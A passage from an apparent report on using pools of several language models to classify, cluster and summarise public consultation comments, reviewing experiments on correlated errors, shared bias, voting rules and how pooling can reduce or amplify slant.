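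An error that isn't political can still favour one side of a consultation. Suppose 60 people support a plan and 40 object. Most supporters use a campaign group's standard arguments, and only 6 write something unusual, compared with 20 objectors. If a summary gives each unusual comment half the space of an ordinary one, the objectors get 34.5 per cent of the space instead of 40. In the next consultation, the campaign group may be on the objectors' side. If 30 of the 60 supporters and only 4 of the 40 objectors write something unusual, the same error gives the objectors about 46 per cent.

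If every model in a pool made this error, the pool would have almost no lean on average but would misstate each consultation by more than 5 points. To detect this, a department would have to compare how much of each side's comments each summary covers.

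## What experiments with panels of models found

Most researchers who study political slant test models one at a time, so their results don't show how a pool of models would answer. In several experiments that combined models' answers, the pools were usually more accurate than a typical member, but they were less biased only where the members erred in different directions.

### Headlines with the groups swapped

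*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) directly tested whether pooling models cancels bias, in this case stereotypes. The researchers showed news headlines to 18 models from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) and asked how likely each headline was to be true. Half the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the researchers had swapped men and women, young and old people, or White and African American people. For example, a report that men were more likely than women to feel better off became a report that women were more likely than men to feel better off. Human volunteers had judged the same headlines in an earlier experiment, so the researchers could compare the models with people.

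To measure bias, the researchers converted the answers to numbers from 0 ("very unlikely") to 1 ("very likely") and compared how likely each model rated good news about different groups. For example, a model that rates good news about White people at 0.70 on average, and good news about African Americans at 0.46, has a bias of +0.24. Because this bias is social rather than partisan, the study can show how a bias behaves in a pool of models, but not whether the pool leans left or right.

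Abels and Lenaerts measured how similar two models' errors are with Yule's Q, a statistic from 1900:

> Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

Each term is a number of headlines. Q is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if at least one of the two models is never right when the other is wrong. Q averaged 0.855 for pairs of models and 0.387 for pairs of people. Suppose that two judges each get 60 of 100 headlines right. They would share 16 of their 40 errors if the errors were independent, about 21 at the people's average Q, and about 29 at the models' average Q.

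Averaging the answers of eight models raised accuracy to 65.2 per cent, from 61 per cent for a typical single model, but did not reduce the largest bias. On genuine headlines about ethnicity, all 18 models were more likely to rate good news about White people as true than good news about African Americans, with biases from +0.06 to +0.33. The mean of those biases was +0.24, the same as the bias of the averaged answers.

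The age headlines gave a different result. On the altered ones, twelve models favoured older people and six favoured younger people. The models' biases averaged about 0.05 in size, whereas the pool's was 0.02. Biases this small may be mostly chance, but the arithmetic of common slant predicts this contrast, since averaging cancelled the bias only where the models leaned in opposite directions.

Averaging can also make a bias easier to detect. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of the models had a statistically significant bias, yet their average did. Sixteen of the 18 leaned towards believing good news about women. Ordinary variation between headlines could hide a lean of that size in a single model, but averaging removed much of the variation and kept the lean. The pooled bias of 0.11 was the same as the mean of the individual models' biases, so averaging made the bias on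 these headlines more certain but no larger, although Abels and Lenaerts write that averaging can exacerbate biases. A department that tested its models separately might therefore find no significant bias in most of them and still have a significantly biased pool.

The pool was also less accurate than its best member, GPT-4o, which alone was right 72.1 per cent of the time. Choosing the eight members by their scores on a general knowledge benchmark, instead of at random, raised the pool's accuracy only to 65.4 per cent and left the ethnicity bias at +0.24. With random members, the average stopped improving at about four models.

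### Learned weights and human members

A simple average gives each member equal influence. Abels and Lenaerts also learned weights from headlines whose status they knew and tested them on others. One method gives each member a fixed weight. The other, which they call an expertise tree, can vary a member's weight by topic, so a member who is reliable on gender but unreliable on ethnicity counts for more on gender. They tried both methods on groups of eight models, groups of eight people, and mixed groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the bias on genuine ethnicity headlines.

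| Group of eight | Combined by | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Simple average | 65.2 | +0.24 |
| Models | Fixed weights | 70.3 | +0.14 |
| Models | Weights by topic | 70.1 | +0.14 |
| People | Simple average | 61.1 | +0.17 |
| People | Weights by topic | 74.9 | +0.08 |
| Models and people | Simple average | 64.1 | +0.21 |
| Models and people | Weights by topic | 77.7 | +0.05 |
| Highest-scoring models and people | Weights by topic | 81.3 | +0.04 |

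Learned weights reduced the models' bias by about 40 per cent, because they could favour the less biased models. Abels and Lenaerts attribute the remaining bias to the models' lack of diversity.

Adding people to a simple average barely helped, because they had the same bias, though a weaker one. The large improvement came from adding people and also using weights that varied by topic. People differ from one another much more than models do, which gave the weighting more variety to draw on. In the groups that mixed people and models, the remaining biases were no longer statistically significant.

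A department could not copy this method directly, because the weights depend on knowing which headlines are real. Consultation comments have no correct labels to check against unless officials read and label some of them. The experiment also used only one set of headlines, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

### Nine judges worth about two

Another way to assess a panel is to calculate how accurate it would be if its members erred independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. One hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

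The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 on the main dataset of 1,000 pairs. By Kish's formula, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Ten human answers drawn at random for each pair were equivalent to 5.8 independent answers.

To predict how accurate a panel of independent judges would be, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed about them. Within each group, he counted how often each judge gave each answer when a given answer was correct. He then simulated the votes by drawing an answer for each judge at random from that judge's record, independently of the other judges, and taking the majority. Over 10,000 repetitions per pair, the simulated panel was right about 94 per cent of the time. The real panel, whose members were just as accurate individually, was right 72 per cent of the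 time.

The 22-point difference arises because the judges were often wrong about the same pairs. All nine were wrong about 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong about fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

Difficult questions make any group of judges err together, and grouping the sentence pairs by difficulty allows for this. Three groups explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap, and ten groups explained 13.5 per cent. However, difficulty was measured by how much people disagreed, so some pairs might be easy for people but hard for every model. Errors on those pairs would still be shared errors.

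The shared errors also leaned towards one answer. "Contradiction" was correct for 16.5 per cent of the pairs, but it accounted for 51 per cent of the wrong answers on pairs that all nine judges got wrong. In a consultation, a similar tendency could lead every model in a pool to classify qualified support as opposition.

Kohli repeated the test on two more inference datasets and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the effective number of judges.

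| | Main dataset | Second inference dataset | Choosing an explanation | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Nine-judge panel | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Independent prediction | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The best single judge matched the panel on the main dataset and beat it on the other three. But a department would have to know in advance which judge was best, and that was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the main dataset but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. A department that picked one of the nine judges at random would have got 67.5 per cent of the main dataset right on average, 4.5 percentage points less than the panel.

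Kohli tried three other ways of combining the judges' votes, but none fixed the panel's shortfall. The first weighted judges by their accuracy, and the second was a standard method that infers each judge's habits from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11 per cent of the gap on any dataset. The third chose weights to minimise correlated error. It closed 20.6 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote at choosing explanations, so a department couldn't rely on it.

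Using models from different developers did not help much either. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models of the same family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. This agrees with the finding by Goel and colleagues that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

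Inference is a reasonable stand-in for sorting comments. If the first sentence is a comment and the second is "The author supports the plan", the three possible answers correspond to support, opposition and no clear position. Most comments are probably easier to judge than Kohli's sentence pairs, since at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. On those 179, the effective number of judges rose only to 2.67, so the judges were still not independent on clearer text. But there is less accuracy to lose when the text is clear, and the gap was only about 7 points on RewardBench, where the panel was right 93 per cent of the time. A department should therefore expect the models in its pool to depend on one another about as much as Kohli's judges did, but to lose less accuracy as a result if most comments are clear. The experiment did not measure political slant.

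### Judges whose biases differed in direction

Pooling worked better in Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, which studied models that grade text. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated about 500 sentences for positive or negative sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. The researchers varied the rating scale and the length of the instructions, which gave 120 designs for each task. They converted all ratings to a 1-to-7 scale and defined a design's bias as the average difference between its ratings and human ratings.

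Averaging three designs that used different models reduced the typical size of the bias by 37 per cent for sentiment and 35 per cent for toxicity. Adding the second design brought the largest reduction, and adding more after the third made little difference.

These reductions are close to the most that averaging could be expected to achieve. Averaging three designs would shrink the typical bias by about 42 per cent if their biases were independent and centred on zero. Most of the bias was therefore specific to individual designs, because some models tended to rate too high and others too low. Changing only the model changed the direction of the bias in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 38 to 53 per cent when only the instructions or the scale changed.

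The benefit fell to 28 per cent for sentiment and 19 per cent for toxicity when all three models had the same instructions and scale. Shared instructions can also give models a common slant. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. The average absolute error was also 0.31, so nearly every design rated toxicity too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale, and longer instructions reduced the effect. A department that sends one badly worded prompt to models from ten companies could give them all the same bias. Varying the prompt as well as the model might avoid this.

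The biases in this experiment were small to begin with, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Developers also have no obvious reason to push their models the same way on these tasks. Political slant may be more like the bias on the ethnicity headlines, where all the models leaned the same way.

A second task in the same study showed both patterns. The ten models judged whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct. On questions where nearly all the designs agreed, every one of GPT-5.6 Terra's 57 errors rejected a correct answer, and every one of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 27 errors accepted a wrong one. Two such models could offset each other. But about four-fifths of all errors came from the 47 most disputed questions, where each of the ten models erred mainly by accepting wrong answers. They may have erred this way partly because many of those answers were wrong.

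The researchers could also have missed some shared errors on this task, because they treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90 per cent of the designs gave it. A mistake that almost every model made would therefore have counted as the right answer.

### A vote on who is speaking

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) measures how much the public speaks at city council meetings. Its system labels each speaker in a recording as an official or a member of the public by a vote among three classifiers. All three use the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with different supporting information. The first is given a fixed set of labelled audio examples. The second is given audio of the people who spoke just before and after, along with provisional labels for them. The third uses other speakers at the same meeting as its examples and refines its labels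 over several passes.

The three classifiers matched the human labels for 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 per cent of 1,761 speakers in five American cities, and a majority vote of the three matched 87.7 per cent. The vote's advantage over the best classifier is about 17 speakers and is not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

These figures don't show whether the errors favour one group, but readers can use the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report to work out how many speakers each method counted as members of the public.

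| | Accuracy (%) | Counted as public | Share of speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | 692 | 39.3 |
| Fixed examples | 84.7 | 560 | 31.8 |
| Neighbouring speakers | 85.2 | 628 | 35.7 |
| Repeated passes | 86.7 | 638 | 36.2 |
| Majority vote | 87.7 | 601 | 34.1 |

All three classifiers undercount the public, and so does their vote. The vote is the most accurate method in the table, but it understates the public's share by 5.2 percentage points, more than either of the two better classifiers does. Someone who wanted to label individual speakers should use the vote. Someone who wanted to know what proportion of speakers were members of the public would get closer with the repeated passes alone. (Liu and colleagues allow for classification errors in their final estimates.)

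Because the experiment used only one model, it is evidence about varying the context a model receives, not about combining models from different developers. It does show, on real records of public participation, that a vote can improve accuracy and increase slant at the same time.

### When another model helps

Much of the apparent contradiction between these results comes from differences in what each pool is compared with. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the three experiments that report accuracy for a pool and for all its possible members.

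| Experiment | Average member | Best member | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (Abels and Lenaerts) | 61.1 | 72.1 | 65.2 |
| Inference, main dataset (Kohli) | 67.5 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Council speakers (Liu and colleagues) | 85.5 | 86.7 | 87.7 |

Every pool beat its average member. Only the council vote, whose members were the most evenly matched, beat its best member by a point or more. The headline pool did worst relative to its best member, which was 11 points ahead of its average member.

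Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, explains why the members' accuracy matters so much. When a weaker model joins a stronger one, the pool can rescue questions that only the weaker model gets right, but it can also damage questions that only the stronger model gets right. The difference in accuracy fixes how these two numbers relate:

> questions at risk of damage = questions open to rescue + difference in accuracy

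Suppose model A labels 80 of 100 comments correctly and model B labels 70 correctly. If B is right about 6 of the comments that A mislabels, its other 64 correct labels are on comments that A also labels correctly. That leaves 16 comments where A is right and B is wrong. Pooling the models could therefore correct 6 of A's labels and spoil 16. To match A's accuracy, the share of the 6 that the pool corrects must be at least 2.7 times the share of the 16 that it spoils. If B also labeled 80 comments correctly, including the same 6, there would be 6 comments in each group, and the pool would beat A by correcting a larger share of the first group than it spoiled of the second.

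Pooling can realise possible gains more often than possible losses when models are less sure of their wrong answers. Ali had each model answer every question repeatedly and combined all the answers, so a model that gave varying answers split its vote. He tested this explanation on ten freely available models with science questions and computer forensics tasks. Rescues minus damage accounted for at least 96 per cent of the variation in how much pairs of models gained from pooling. The plain correlation between two models' results accounted for at most 9 per cent, although a version adjusted for accuracy did much better. A department that chose a second model only because its errors correlated weakly with those of the first could easily choose one that does more harm than good.

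Ali's account is about accuracy, but it also helps to explain the slant in the council vote. Compared with the repeated passes alone, the vote wrongly labelled 27 fewer officials as members of the public but missed 10 more real members of the public, a net gain of 17 correct labels. Together, however, these changes lowered the number of speakers counted as public by 37, when it was already too low. A pool reduces slant only if the labels it changes move the total towards the benchmark.

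The same condition explains why averaging reduced bias in the judge-design study, where models erred in both directions, but not on the ethnicity headlines, where they all erred in the same direction.

### Pools that read political arguments

In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to place each of 23,228 arguments from *Question Time*, a British television debate programme, on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or mark it as not political. Each model scored every argument five times. The researchers then formed three pools: all 22 models, five models built to reason step by step, and 12 models that gave a political score more often than they declined to.

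To check the scores, the researchers chose 100 clearly political arguments and showed pairs of them to British volunteers, who said which was further left or further right. They built a human ranking from 934 pairs, each judged six times, and compared it with the rankings from each model and each pool. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

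All three pools scored about 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 of GPT 4.5, the best single model listed. The advantage came from unclear cases. On pairs where the volunteers and the pool of 12 both gave a clear answer, the pools scored between 0.69 and 0.79, while Claude 3.5 Haiku alone reached 0.86. For ranking arguments, a pool is a reasonable choice when a department doesn't know which model is best or expects many borderline comments.

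Robinson and colleagues conclude that ambiguity explains more of the disagreement between models and people than systematic ideological bias does. Their test could detect some kinds of bias, such as a model placing arguments about migration too far right compared with arguments about tax. It couldn't detect a shift that affects every argument equally, and pooling wouldn't remove such a shift if all the models shared it. For example, if 100 arguments were spread evenly on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right) and every model placed each one 10 points too far left, the ranking would still be perfect, but a department that counted everything below 50 as left-wing would count about 60 arguments instead of 50.

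Research on political bias in summaries doesn't fill the gap. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five models separately summarise debates in the US Congress. They averaged the models' neutrality scores but didn't combine the summaries.

None of these experiments measured partisan slant in a pooled summary of citizen input. Huang and colleagues' test, in which a model picked the fairest of several news summaries, came closer, but it used one model family at a time and did not merge any summaries.

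## What pooling does when comments are grouped, labelled and summarised

Most of the panel experiments pooled answers to one question at a time, but software processes a consultation in several steps. It groups similar comments, lists themes, assigns comments to those themes and writes a summary. The pool combines a different kind of output at each step, so the same five models can reduce a slant at one step and increase it at the next.

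### Rewriting comments before the analysis

Some projects split up comments before analysing them, because people often raise several issues at once. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from France's Grand Débat National, a nationwide consultation held in 2019. Annotators split 1,231 answers into 2,285 single-topic arguments, with up to 11 in one answer. A language model rewrote each argument so that it made sense by itself, and the annotators corrected the result. The researchers then trained small models on this material and used them to process 240,000 answers. The rewritten arguments formed better clusters than the original answers.

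Lequeu and colleagues cite research linking clear writing to socioeconomic status, so rewriting comments in a uniform style should help software treat people alike. But a mistake in the rewriting affects every later stage. Suppose someone writes, "Great, another tax on driving to work", and the rewriting model turns it into "The author welcomes the tax". Five models that read the new version will all record support, but only because they were all given the same mistake.

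For the hand-corrected set, the software usually drew the rewriting model at random from GPT-4.1, Qwen 3 32B and two sizes of Llama. Random assignment is a form of pooling. If the four models wrongly turned 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent of objections into support, about 5 per cent of objections in a large consultation would be reversed. Averaging all four models' results would give the same figure but cost four times as much. Both methods keep whatever slant the four models share.

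### Grouping similar comments

If several models each sort the comments into groups, their groups won't match. Consensus clustering is a standard way to combine them. The software counts how many models put each pair of comments in the same group, then regroups the comments using those counts as a measure of similarity.

Take four comments on a rent cap:

- **A:** "My rent went up 20 per cent and I can't afford to move."
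- **B:** "Landlords are pricing families out of this area."
- **C:** "I let one flat, and I'd sell it if you capped the rent."
- **D:** "I rent, and a cap would leave me fewer flats to choose from."

Three of the five models grouped comment D with A and B, perhaps because all three are about tenants. The other two grouped D with C, because both comments object to the cap. The table shows how many models grouped each pair together.

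| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | | 0 | 3 |
| C | | | 2 |

If the department puts two comments in the same group whenever more than half of the models do, D joins A and B. A report that describes this group as tenants worried about high rents will leave out D's objection. The rule is a majority vote on each pair of comments, so it can enlarge a shared slant just as a vote on labels can. The final groups also don't show that D was a close call, as the counts of 3 and 2 do.

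The counts can also conflict. Two of three models might group comment X with Y, and two might group Y with Z, but only one might group X with Z. The department then has to decide whether the majorities for X with Y and Y with Z are enough to keep all three comments together, or whether every pair needs a majority.

Consensus clustering helps only if the models form the groups themselves. Many systems instead convert each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and group the comments by distance. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes one example, Talk to the City. A project building on Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations used it to place similar arguments near each other on a map. If a department uses one set of embeddings and the same clustering settings throughout, its five models can only name groups that already exist.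 Every count in the table would be 5 or 0, which would look like perfect agreement.

Texts with similar meanings can also take opposite positions. "Cap rents now" and "Capping rents now would be a disaster" share a subject and most of their words, so an embedding could easily place them together. To get real variety at this step, a department would have to use several embedding models or ask each language model to sort the comments itself.

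### Grouping people by their votes

Polis, an online discussion platform, groups people instead of texts. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. The software then groups participants who voted alike, so the grouping doesn't depend on a language model's reading of the text. If someone posts a sarcastic statement, the other participants interpret it when they vote.

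Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that Polis publishes its clustering algorithms, so anyone can verify how it identifies consensus and minority views. They also describe preserving minority perspectives as a challenge for any system that reduces thousands of contributions to a few groups. Clustering can still merge a small group with unusual votes into a larger one.

A department can't apply this method to comments it has already received, because nobody has voted on them. Later stages of the method can also use language models. Lequeu and colleagues describe 2023 work that explored using them alongside Polis to summarise discussions, identify topics, moderate statements and predict votes. A slanted summary of a Polis discussion is at least easier to detect, because readers can compare it with the vote counts.

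### Deciding which themes to keep

When several models each list the themes they find, the department needs a rule for combining the lists. The choice of rule matters most for minority concerns. Suppose each of five models has a 40 per cent chance of noticing such a concern, independently of the others. If the department keeps every theme that any model finds, it will keep the concern 92 per cent of the time, because all five models miss it only 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). If it keeps only themes that at least three models find, it will keep the concern 32 per cent of the time, less often than if it used a single model.

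If the models always notice or miss the concern together, every rule preserves it 40 per cent of the time. Real pools probably fall between this case and full independence. If the models notice or miss the concern together in half of all consultations and act independently in the other half, keeping every theme preserves it 66 per cent of the time, and requiring a majority preserves it 36 per cent.

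Keeping every theme also adds more spurious ones, such as a theme based on a single misread comment. The next table assumes 20 possible spurious themes, each of which a model lists with probability 0.1, and a common concern that each model notices with probability 0.9. It also assumes that the models do this independently of one another.

| Rule | Common concern kept | Minority concern kept | Spurious themes listed |
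|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 90% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Any of five models | over 99.9% | 92% | 8.2 |
| At least two of five | over 99.9% | 66% | 1.6 |
| At least three of five | 99% | 32% | 0.2 |

Requiring two models to agree does better in every column than using a single model. Requiring three to agree gives the cleanest list but widens the gap between common and minority concerns.

The rule for combining the models' lists can also change a political slant. Suppose that supporters and objectors each make five arguments, and that each of five models independently lists each supporting argument with probability 0.6 and each objection with probability 0.4. On average, a single model will list three supporting arguments and two objections. Keeping only the arguments that most models list will leave 3.4 and 1.6, while keeping every argument that any model lists will leave 4.9 and 4.6. Keeping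 everything nearly removes the slant, which averaging couldn't do, because the slant consists of omissions and an objection is kept if even one model lists it. This rule wouldn't correct unfair wording shared by all five models, and it would help much less if they all omitted the same objections.

The Department for Transport's tool looks for rare themes, called "golden insights", as well as main ones. When the tool and human analysts worked separately, it found about 75 per cent of the analysts' themes. In live consultations the figure was 90 per cent, but reviewers there started from the tool's list, which may have made them less likely to notice missing themes.

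Officials also read a random sample of responses, large enough for about 95 per cent confidence that no main theme is missing. This check doesn't depend on any model, but it is less likely to catch rare concerns. A sample of 100 responses will almost certainly include a concern that 5 per cent of people raise. If 1 per cent raise it, which would be 500 people in a consultation with 50,000 responses, the chance falls to 63 per cent. The department would need to read about 300 responses to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

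### Deciding which themes are the same

Before a department can count how many models found a theme, it has to decide when two themes are the same. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this is. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the federal food benefit for people on low incomes. In one test, each model described each comment's main argument in a word or two of its own, and the researchers repeated this with five versions of the prompt.

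GPT and Gemini each produced an average of about 235 different themes per run, Llama 162 and Mistral 137. Overlap is the number of themes that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 13 per cent for the same model with different prompts, but 3 per cent for different models. At 3 per cent, two lists of 200 themes have about 12 in common. Some of the gap comes from wording, since "small store burden" and "small business impact" count as different themes.

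A majority rule based on exact wording would therefore delete almost everything. The department has to merge similar themes first, and if one model does this, its judgement affects the whole list. It might merge "small landlords will sell up" into "effects on the housing market", and no later vote would restore the objection. Different levels of detail can also create a slant. If the models divide one side's arguments into eight themes and the other's into three, the first side will seem to have made more arguments.

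### Assigning comments to themes

Once officials have approved the list of themes, the models label each comment, and a vote decides which ones apply. The Department for Transport found that majority voting improved performance, particularly on measures of how themes rank by frequency. A consultation report depends heavily on that ranking, and the department says in its guidance that it prefers phrases such as "a dominant view" to exact percentages.

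Voting can't assign a comment to a theme that isn't on the list. The department's evaluation cites a test by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which language models both found the themes and assigned them. The best F1 score against a human analysis was 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and both missed and wrongly assigned themes lower the score. The department's own tool scored 0.75 when human researchers supplied the themes. The two tests used different data, but the comparison suggests that mistakes in finding themes make the later labelling much less accurate.

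Voting also favours comments that are easy for the models to read. Suppose that 100 people raise a concern in formal letters and another 100 raise it in slang, and that each model recognises it in 90 per cent of the letters and 40 per cent of the slang comments. One model will count about 90 and 40, while a majority vote of five independent models will count about 99 and 32. If objectors write informally more often than supporters do, voting will widen the gap between how often the two sides' concerns are recognised, even though no model treats a comment differently because of the side it takes.

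The Department for Transport acknowledges that models may do worse on slang and poor English. It cites Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), who found that models' labelling errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed, but not in a consistent pattern across groups. In the department's own research, members of the public who worried about how models would handle poor English thought human analysts could have the same problem.

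Sarcasm is a particular risk when the models label comments as support or opposition. If three of five models take "Great, another tax on driving to work" literally, the majority vote records support, and the final label doesn't show that the other two models labelled the comment as opposition. Keeping the vote counts alongside the labels would preserve that disagreement.

Models can also skip comments. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* reports that when Lambeth council in London tested chatbots on consultation responses, the chatbots assigned themes inconsistently between queries and left some responses out. The council then built a tool that sends responses in batches with the same settings. A department that pools models has to decide how to count a missing answer. If two of five models skip a comment and two of the other three find a theme in it, the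 theme has a majority of the three answers but not of the five models. Counting a missing answer as a "no" would undercount themes in the kinds of comment that models tend to skip.

In some cases no theme has a majority. Najera and colleagues ran a second test in which the models chose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up. The table compares the four models' most frequent answers in the two tests, as percentages of comments.

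| | Own wording | Experts' categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four chose the same theme | 1.4 | 29.9 |
| Two different themes | 13.9 | 49.0 |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3 | 12.4 |
| Disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3 | 8.7 |

The researchers grouped similar wordings before counting but had no principled way to decide how similar two wordings had to be, so the figures for own wording are rather uncertain. When four models choose three or four different themes, no theme has more than half the votes. A strict majority rule would therefore have left at least 78 per cent of comments without a theme in the first test and at least 12 per cent in the second.

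The models also differed in how well they identified themes. Using the experts' categories, Gemini chose the same theme as the researchers for 70 per cent of a labelled sample, GPT for 63 per cent, Llama for 55 per cent and Mistral for 41 per cent. All four correctly identified support or opposition at least 91 per cent of the time. Giving each model an equal vote is therefore much safer for counting supporters and opponents than for counting their reasons.

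### Writing the summary

A department can average several models' numbers or count their votes, but it can't average their summaries. *Multi-LLM Text Summarization* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes what it describes as the first framework for summarising with several models. Both versions of the framework end by choosing one model's draft.

In the centralised version, each model writes a summary from the same prompt. One of them, the central model, then reads the anonymised drafts, picks the best and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. If its confidence is too low, the models can write new drafts after seeing the previous ones. In the decentralised version, all the models vote on the drafts, including their own, and a draft wins if it gets more than half of the votes. If none does, the models can try again. If there is still no majority after the final round, the draft by a designated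 tie-breaker model wins.

Choosing one draft keeps that draft's slant instead of averaging the slants of all the drafts. If three drafts have slants of +30, +20 and −20 points, their average is +10, but the published summary will have a slant of +30, +20 or −20. The choice also depends on the tendencies of the models making it. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher scores to models that resemble them, and a central model could likewise favour a draft by a model that resembles it. In a decentralised pool of two, a draft needs both votes, so whenever each model prefers its own draft, the department gets the tie-breaker's summary.

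Fang and colleagues tested the method on scientific papers and government reports, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. They scored each summary by how many words and phrases it shared with a human-written one. On average, the centralised version scored 73 per cent higher than single models, and the decentralised version scored 70 per cent higher. Adding a third model or more rounds did not improve the scores further.

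These results don't show whether the method reduces slant. A summary can share many words with a human-written one and still leave out an argument. Seven people rated the summaries for coherence, conciseness and fluency without seeing the original documents, so they couldn't have noticed omissions. The raters and the framework both generally preferred GPT-4o mini's summaries. If a pool keeps choosing the same member's drafts, its summaries will have that member's slant.

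Later systems merge the models' work instead. Najera and colleagues describe Thematic-LM, a 2025 system that combines labels from several agents into a single list of themes. A department could similarly merge whole drafts by asking one model to write a text that includes every argument from any of them. If five independent drafts each include an objection 40 per cent of the time, at least one will include it 92 per cent of the time. But if the merging model drops 40 per cent of the points that it finds in only one or two drafts, the objection will survive about 68 per cent of the time, and nearly half of the gain over a single draft will be lost. The merging model also chooses the order, emphasis and wording, so it can introduce its own slant into the summary after the other steps have reduced the pool's slant.

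A department could choose the writing model for its low slant without giving up much quality. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the overall scores of 18 models ranged from 0.550 to 0.622. The top five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, were within 0.013 of one another. Neutrality is only one of the four measures averaged in the score, so a department would still need to test slant separately.

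### Publishing the drafts side by side

The department could also skip the merging and publish every model's draft. Najera and colleagues favour a similar approach for themes, with each model's reading labelled with the model's name so that a reviewer can see and challenge the alternatives. Enríquez and colleagues recommend offering people several options, because a single recommendation can anchor their judgement.

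A reader given drafts at +30, +20 and −20 would at least see that the models describe the consultation differently. But five drafts take five times as long to read as one, so an official will probably condense them for the minister, doing the merging that a model would otherwise have done. A minister could also quote whichever draft suits the government best. And if all the drafts leave out the same objection, comparing them won't reveal it.

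Victoria University of Wellington worked with New Zealand's business, education and primary industries ministries to test three language models for summarising and analysing submissions to real consultations. The university's project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't name the models or say how their results differed, and refers readers to a separate report, *Using LLMs in Public Consultation Submissions*. Such a trial can show differences in slant if all three models summarise the same submissions, but if each ministry uses a different model, the differences could come from the consultations instead.

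Such a trial would also need a summary written by people, because three models can share a slant. People can write one even for large consultations. Eddie Clark, a public law lecturer at the same university who is critical of using AI on submissions, notes in RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* that people processed large numbers of submissions before AI became widely available.

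### What agreement between models is worth

The results on SNAP suggest that officials should be cautious about taking agreement among the models as confirmation that a label is right. When the models used their own wording for themes, each correctly identified support or opposition in 93 to 96 per cent of the labelled sample. If their errors had been independent, at least one of the four would have been wrong on about 22 per cent of comments, so the models would have disagreed that often. They disagreed on only 6.3 per cent, which suggests that they often made the same errors.

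This comparison is rough because the 6.3 per cent is based on each model's most frequent answer over several runs, which removes some random errors, and because the researchers' labels may contain mistakes that make all four models look wrong. Even so, the models probably misread many of the same comments, and an official looking only at the labels would see that the models agreed unanimously on those comments.

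Agreement also depends on the themes that the models can choose from. When Najera and colleagues gave the models a fixed list, agreement on the same comments rose from 1.4 to 29.9 per cent. They argue that the list suppresses disagreement without resolving it. However, human analysts also use fixed lists, because otherwise they couldn't compare their counts. The danger is that if an argument has no theme of its own on the list, all the models may put it under the same nearby theme and appear to confirm one another.

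Models often disagree about labels for reasons other than politics. When a convenience store worker objected that minimum stock levels would make fresh food go to waste, the models' labels included "small store burden" and "inventory waste", both reasonable descriptions of the objection. By contrast, a trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin wrote that families there rely on small local shops that accept SNAP. A human annotator labelled the letter "Rule changes accelerate food insecurity". After seeing one another's labels, the models moved towards labels such as "Rural Access" and "Need for access", which name the topic but leave out the claim that the rule would do harm.

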